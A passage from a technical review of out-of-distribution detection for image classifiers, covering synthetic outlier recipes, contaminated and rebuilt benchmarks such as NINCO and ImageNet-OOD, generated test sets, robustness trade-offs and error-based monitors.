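The last row of that table covers several ways of making outliers. Regmi adds gradients for Waterbirds, aircraft, cars and ImageNet, but uses Gaussian noise for CelebA. For CIFAR-10 the program shuffles a random 20% of the pixels, and for CIFAR-100 it shuffles the 10% with the largest gradients. The score also differs between tests, and Regmi tunes the settings on a separate set of OOD images. Yoo and colleagues criticise choices of this kind.

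The supplement and an earlier version of the paper, Regmi's *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (2024), compare the recipes directly. The table gives the best AUROC for each recipe, with a dash where there is no result.

| Way of making outliers | Waterbirds | Aircraft | Cars | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the largest gradients | 97.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 98.0% | 88.3% |
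| Shuffle the pixels with the largest gradients | 97.4% | 83.9% | 85.5% | 98.3% | 91.4% |
| Shuffle random pixels | 96.5% | – | – | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Add Gaussian noise | 91.7% | – | – | 98.1% | 88.3% |

Adding gradients is clearly better on datasets of similar aircraft and cars. On other datasets, simple operations do about as well or better. Shuffling random pixels, a fixed transformation that doesn't use the classifier, comes within one point of the gradient method on Waterbirds and beats it by about two points on CIFAR-100. Regmi suggests that gradients are less reliable on CIFAR-100 because the classifier's accuracy is only about 77%.

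Other parts of the training can matter more than the outliers. On CIFAR-100, with the same outliers, AUROC fell from 91.4% to 85.3% when the features were divided by their length instead of standardised. This 6.1-point drop is twice the difference between the best and worst recipes in the table. Better outliers may therefore explain only part of the 3.3-point lead that Regmi's detector has over rotation prediction on CIFAR-100.

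### What replaces the choice of transformation

These methods have an advantage over rotation when the training images have no right way up. A rotated screw still looks ordinary, but a screw with its most recognisable pixels destroyed probably doesn't. The methods can also target a particular weakness of the classifier, as Regmi's outliers do by keeping a misleading background. In Regmi's six tests above, AUROC was 2 to 12 points higher than with rotation prediction. But on MVTec AD, which includes screws, GCOS gained only 0.8 points over training without outliers.

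The developer still has to decide how far from the training data the reference distribution q should lie. With mixing, this distance is set by the number of images mixed, and in Regmi's method by the strength α. Karzanov and Detyniecki use the 95th and 99th percentiles for every dataset, which avoids tuning but assumes that useful outliers always lie in that range. These settings are hard to tune without real outliers, and a bad choice can make detection much worse. When Regmi raised the weight of the outlier loss from 1 to 10, AUROC on cars fell from 91.9% to 50.0%, no better than guessing.

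Part of q can also come from someone else's data. Wang and colleagues start with an existing set of outliers, and a generator's output depends on the images its developers trained it on. Ilyas and colleagues found that the quality of the labels on their generated outliers affected detection more than the number of labels.

Anyone using these methods still has to decide what kind of difference matters. Mixing classes produces objects that belong to no class, and Regmi's gradients remove the features that identify an object. A scratched bottle is still a bottle, so a factory looking for scratches might do better with pasted patches.

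## How test sets decide what counts as outside

To measure a detector, a tester also has to choose images to represent everything outside the training distribution. AUROC averages over those images, so the result depends on the mix. CSI, trained on CIFAR-10 without labels, has an AUROC of 99.8% against house numbers and 89.2% against CIFAR-100. The same detector would score 94.5% on a test set with equal shares of the two, and 98.7% on one with nine house numbers for every CIFAR-100 image. Neither mix is right unless the tester knows which images the detector will receive in use.

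### Tests that colour statistics can pass

Ahmed and Courville object in *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) that standard tests measure how well a detector tells research datasets apart, which no application needs. A detector can score well by picking up only traces of how people collected and compressed the images. They argue that a model in use should cope with a new camera but flag a new kind of object. Which changes matter depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a program that classifies scenes, but it should make no difference to one that recognises beds.

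To support the complaint, they built a deliberately crude detector. It models the colour values of single pixels in CIFAR-10 with a mixture of three Gaussians per colour channel, so it uses no information about edges or shapes. They measured its average precision instead of its AUROC. To calculate this, they ranked all the images from most to least unusual, noted at each outlier what share of the images so far were outliers, and averaged these shares. If the only two outliers come first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 75%. Random guessing scores roughly the share of outliers in the test.

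The crude detector scored between 96.8% and 99.8% on four of five standard test sets. On the fifth, a set of cropped scenes, many of them almost uniform in colour, it scored 58.1%. Ahmed and Courville then trained on nine classes of CIFAR-10 and used the tenth as the outliers, repeating this for every class. The crude detector averaged 11.2% on this test, where guessing would give 10%. Using an ordinary classifier's confidence to detect outliers gave 34.9%, or 40.2% if the network also learned to predict rotations. Learning rotations helped much more for cats (38.1% to 53.1%) than for ships (28.4% to 29.4%).

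They recommend this held-out-class test over the one-class set-up because, they say, someone with a single normal class is in practice usually looking for subtle variations of the same object, not very different things. This objection somewhat weakens the evidence for rotation, much of which comes from the one-class set-up, although rotation also helped in their own test.

Irrelevant clues can remain when a class is held out. In ImageNet, ringneck snakes usually appear in someone's hand and race cars on a track, so a detector could respond to the hand or the track rather than the animal or the car. Ahmed and Courville therefore hold out each class in turn, so that one such quirk doesn't decide the result.

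### Training classes among the test outliers

Testers can also mislabel familiar objects as outliers, just as developers can mislabel a transformed image that still belongs to the training distribution. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, looked for this error in test sets for classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They inspected 400 random images from each set by eye and ignored unclear cases.

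| Test set | Contents | Images that show a training class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes | 59.5% |
| Species | Plants, animals and fungi | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes far from the training classes in a word hierarchy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes close to the training classes | 41.6% |
| Textures | Patterns | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that a classifier labels confidently | 20.2% |
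| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs that people marked as OOD | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole category overlaps with a training class, as "hayfield" in Places does with "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases a picture happens to include an object from a training class. A photograph of a table knife may also show a plate, and many of the striped texture images show zebras.

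These errors limit the score that any detector can reach. Suppose a perfect detector treats the Places images of familiar objects like other ID images and accepts 95% of them. It would accept 0.595 × 95%, or 57%, of the supposed outliers. Its AUROC would be 0.405 × 100% + 0.595 × 50%, or 70%.

Familiar objects in test images can also make a better network look worse. One test photograph shows a flying fox, which is not an ImageNet class, but the background contains oranges, which belong to one. A strong network detected the oranges and accepted the image, which counted as a mistake. A weaker one labelled the image "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and rejected it, which counted as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the familiar objects from their sample of Species, the share of outliers that the strong network accepted fell by 25.6 percentage points with confidence as the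 score, and by 33.2 with a score based on distances between features. The contaminated test had therefore understated the performance of both detectors, especially the one based on feature distances.

Their replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They checked every image themselves, with a network's five best guesses beside it as a reminder of the 1,000 classes. They excluded anything that might fit any name ImageNet gives a class. This ruled out Sumatran orangutans because one class has the name "orangutan", even though the scientific name beside it covers only the Bornean species. They kept northern elephant seals because biologists distinguish them from sea lions.

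On NINCO, many detectors did not consistently do better than using the classifier's confidence alone. Bitterwolf and colleagues also made simple artificial images, like those a broken camera might produce. Many detectors missed these supposedly easy outliers, especially some that did well on natural photographs. A good score on one kind of outlier is therefore weak evidence that a detector will do well on the other.

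A test set whose labels have been carefully checked can still be an unrepresentative selection. Bitterwolf and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might be given, so they aimed for varied and difficult classes.

### Unfamiliar objects or unfamiliar appearance

NINCO's images come from several sources and may look different from ImageNet's in ways that have nothing to do with their subjects. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, wanted test images with a semantic shift and as little covariate shift as possible. They took 31,807 images of 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, whose creators collected the images in the same way as those of the 1,000 training classes, and removed several kinds of doubtful class:

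- Broader and narrower versions of a training class. "Frozen dessert", for example, includes ice cream.
- All living things, because ImageNet's hierarchy of names is unreliable for them. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the hierarchy doesn't connect the two.
- Classes that a classifier might reasonably treat as familiar. A network trained on dogs and vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, and a cat would then be a new sort of animal and not a new class.
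- Classes that people can't tell apart by eye, such as violas and violins.

Selecting classes by hand took 20 hours, and manually reviewing images took six more. The resulting test set has no living things, while 35 of NINCO's 64 classes come from the Species collection. The two teams used the same training data and much the same definition of "outside" but built very different test sets.

Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average AUROC for four of these scores. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys and other renditions of the training classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of those classes. In the last two columns, both datasets count as ID because the training labels still apply to their images.

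| Score | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-Sketch against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| ViM (features and logits) | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B (simplified features) | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |

The newer scores beat plain confidence by up to 5.5 points on OpenImage-O, but none of the nine beats it by as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD. An AUROC below 50% in the last two columns means a detector usually ranks a sketch of a familiar object as more unusual than a photograph of an unfamiliar one. This error occurs more often with the newer scores than with plain confidence.

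Sketches might be further from the training images than the photographs in ImageNet-OOD are. To control for this, Yang and colleagues compared groups of images at similar distances from ImageNet, measured in the features of a separate network. ViM and two other newer scores still detected the renditions more easily than the unfamiliar objects.

Even a simple geometric transformation can make a detector rank an image as less normal without changing its class. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier remained 98% confident and correct. The detector ViM had ranked the original as more normal than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but it ranked the enlarged version above only 61.6% of them. This example is a single photograph, but a test on five networks with random weights also suggests that scores can respond to the transformation itself. Although these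 networks had learned from no distribution, several scores flagged heavily blurred photographs at better than chance. On ImageNet-OOD, the same scores stayed near chance, at about 50%.

All nine scores use ordinary classifiers, so the study doesn't show how a network trained on transformed images would behave. But its results are a reason to be cautious about blurred or recoloured outliers, which might make a detector even more sensitive to appearance.

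### Generating the test images

*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) generates test images from the training set instead of using other datasets. Its "Near OoD" images look like the training images but belong to none of their classes, while its "Shifted" images look different but belong to one of those classes.

They train one image generator for each kind. For Near OoD images, the generator minimises

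L_GAN + λ_p · V − λ_s · M.

L_GAN is the usual loss for producing realistic images. V is the visual difference from training images, measured in the features of a pretrained network, and M is the disagreement among several classifiers. For Shifted images, the signs of V and M are reversed, so the generator changes the appearance while the classifiers continue to agree.

M is the entropy of the classifiers' average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If one classifier is certain of "cat" and another is certain of "dog", the average prediction is evenly split and M is 0.69. If both are evenly split between "cat" and "dog", M is zero because their predictions are the same. Mukhoti and colleagues keep a Near OoD image only if its M falls in a middle range, which is 0.2 to 0.6 for CIFAR-10. An image with a lower M might belong to a training class, and one with a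 higher M might be too strange to be a hard test.

Four vision transformers had AUROCs of 85% to 91% on ImageNet-O but 77% to 85% on Near OoD images. For Shifted images, Mukhoti and colleagues instead measured the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. This gap was 2% to 4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 23% to 29% on Shifted ones. A classifier can do well on this measure by recognising the object or by being suitably unsure, without having to reject the image.

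The Near OoD images also worked as synthetic outliers. Mukhoti and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with different sets of outliers and tested it on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs. AUROC was 79.5% without outliers, 80.0% with images of house numbers, 83.1% with CIFAR-10 and 84.4% with Near OoD images. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 78.8%. Many Near OoD images consist of familiar patches in an odd order, so outliers evidently don't need to depict real objects to be useful.

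Networks that did well on the generated tests generally did well on conventional ones too. Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that testers might not need a separate OOD dataset. This follows only if the conventional tests predict success in use, which Ahmed and Courville doubt. Results on the two kinds of test could also agree simply because a better network does better on almost everything.

### Recognise or reject

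Robustness researchers use many of the same altered images as developers of detectors, but for the opposite purpose. Robustness researchers blur or brighten a photograph of a dog and expect the classifier to answer "dog", while a detector trained with such photographs as outliers learns to reject them.

Li and colleagues measured how much outlier exposure reduces robustness. They trained two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one with photographs of other objects as outliers, and tested both on corrupted photographs of familiar classes and on photographs of those classes from other datasets. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10%. The outliers were correctly labelled, so the classifier had apparently become less confident about unfamiliar appearance in general. This experiment didn't include transformed training images, but Techapanurak and colleagues found that training with corrupted images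 reduced accuracy, which suggests that transformed images carry a similar risk.

The right choice depends on how often the classifier is still correct and on what a mistake costs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened CIFAR-10 test images by a factor of 2, 3 or 4, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a mistake costs C, and a rejected image is worth nothing. With accuracy a, rejecting the images is better when

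C > a / (1 − a).

Rejecting pictures brightened by a factor of 2 is better than labeling them only if a mistake does more than 4.1 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. At a factor of 4, the threshold drops to 0.6. A photo album should therefore label the slightly brightened pictures, while a drone looking for a place to land might do better to reject them.

Recognising a changed image is better when the change is irrelevant and the label still applies, as when a hospital buys a new scanner and the system can still read the scans. Rejecting the image makes more sense when the change has destroyed the evidence for the label or is itself the fault to be detected. For example, an upside-down bottle under a fixed factory camera is still a bottle, but something has gone wrong on the line. CSI with class labels avoids part of the conflict because it still learns to recognise the dog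 in a rotated image.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

Guérin and colleagues propose to stop asking whether an image is outside the distribution. A monitor, in their sense, is a program that discards a classifier's unsafe predictions. They define the scope of a classifier f as the images it gets right,

D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)},

where Ω(x) is the correct label. A good monitor accepts images in the scope and rejects the rest. They call this task out-of-model-scope detection.

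Researchers tested whether out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is an adequate substitute for detecting a classifier's errors, using two networks and 27 sets of OOD images. The sets contained unfamiliar classes, altered photographs (brightened, blurred or pixelated) and adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause mistakes. Because the researchers knew which images were OOD, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. Even with unfamiliar classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on in-distribution images. With altered photographs and adversarial attacks, it missed more errors and also discarded many correct predictions.

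The figure of 7% depends heavily on the mix of images. A classifier with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 mistakes on 10,000 ordinary images. If the tester adds 10,000 images of unfamiliar classes, the classifier gets all of them wrong, and the perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 mistakes, or 94%. With only 100 such images, the detector catches 100 of 730, or 14%. Where unfamiliar objects are rare, OOD detection could therefore protect a system much less than the published figures suggest.

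The best score also depends on the task. Yang and colleagues compared both tasks on ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD. The largest logit beat confidence by 0.7 points at finding unfamiliar classes but lost by 2.8 points at finding errors (84.1% against 86.9%). Its small lead came from giving higher scores to ImageNet photographs that the classifier had got wrong, not from flagging unfamiliar objects better. Those higher scores improve the result when the misclassified photographs count as ID, but worsen it when they count as errors.

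Other researchers have adopted the proposal. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) judges monitors by whether they reject misclassified images, and *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based landing, describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for errors. Testing whether a monitor rejects misclassified images seems better when the monitor only has to protect a classifier's users, because it measures what they care about and doesn't penalise the monitor for accepting a sideways zebra that the classifier recognises.

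Defining the outside by a classifier's errors leaves some of the old difficulties. The tester still has to choose the images and their proportions. Every image also needs a correct label, and Guérin and colleagues themselves ask whether a dog in an extremely overexposed image still counts as a dog. The scope changes whenever developers retrain the classifier. A biologist searching for new species needs to separate them from blurred pictures of known ones, but counting errors does not distinguish the two. The definition also doesn't apply to a one-class factory detector, which has no classifier.

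### The charge that classifiers answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues put the blame on the detectors more than on the tests. They presented the argument at the machine-learning conference ICML as a position paper, *Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (2025), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. OOD detection asks whether an image comes from a different distribution.
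2. A classifier learns only what separates its training classes. A network trained on cats and dogs has no reason to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane.
3. Unfamiliar images can therefore have the same features as familiar ones, so distance between features is an unreliable sign.
4. A classifier's uncertainty is about which label to choose. An image with two familiar objects may leave it unsure, and an unfamiliar image with one familiar-looking detail may leave it certain.
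5. Scores based on features or uncertainty therefore make errors that a better formula cannot remove.

For the third premise, they trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. It was 95% accurate, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and a distance-based score distinguished dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of just 53.7%. With ImageNet networks, they trained a linear classifier on the features of in-distribution images and the outliers it would have to find. Even with this unfair advantage, it couldn't fully separate the harder outlier sets from the in-distribution images.

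They also found that most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of outlier. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the distance-based score by more than ten points on average. But the directions that helped with one set of outliers made other sets harder to detect, so a developer who hasn't seen the outliers can't know which directions to keep.

For the fourth premise, they compared ImageNet photographs that fit several labels with the unfamiliar objects in ImageNet-OOD. Uncertainty separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 60%. It was also no better than guessing on the striped images in Textures, but this result is weaker than it looks because Bitterwolf and colleagues found that many of those images show zebras, an ImageNet class. The broader figures don't depend on the Textures result. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, confidence-based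 detectors set to accept 95% of ID images also accepted an average of 66.5% of outliers.

Larger networks reduce the problem but don't remove it. Using the confidence score, 83.2% of the outliers in ImageNet-OOD were accepted as in-distribution with a small network, and 56.2% with the largest network tested, which had been trained on a vast collection of web images. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K also did markedly better on ImageNet-OOD, but ImageNet-OOD's images come from ImageNet-21K, so some of the gain from pretraining may be another form of contamination.

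Even a perfect model of the training distribution would not be enough. Li and colleagues consider ID data from a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring by the true ID density flags values far from zero on either side and gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, gives 92.1% because it treats larger values as more unusual, and the outliers tend to be larger than the ID data. The best score depends on the outlier distribution as well as the ID distribution, as the theory of reference distributions also concludes.

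Training with outliers supplies some of that missing information. In Li and colleagues' experiments, outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of unfamiliar classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. They also tried what they consider the most natural remedy, adding an "anything else" class. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network was good at putting bottles and cans in the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. They conclude that the examples must represent the inputs the detector will receive, and that developers often can't arrange this.

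The premises are hard to dispute, but the evidence does not fully support the conclusion. Li and colleagues treat the linear classifier's remaining errors as irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. A score can also be useful even if it measures something slightly different from what it is meant to detect, as their own results with larger networks suggest. Work on such scores has continued. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), which appeared a few months later, looks for a reliable detector in the logits and describes NINCO and ImageNet-OOD as benchmarks.

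The second premise also applies less to networks that learn to predict rotations, because they have to learn more than the differences between classes. This may be why rotation prediction helped in Ahmed and Courville's held-out-class test.
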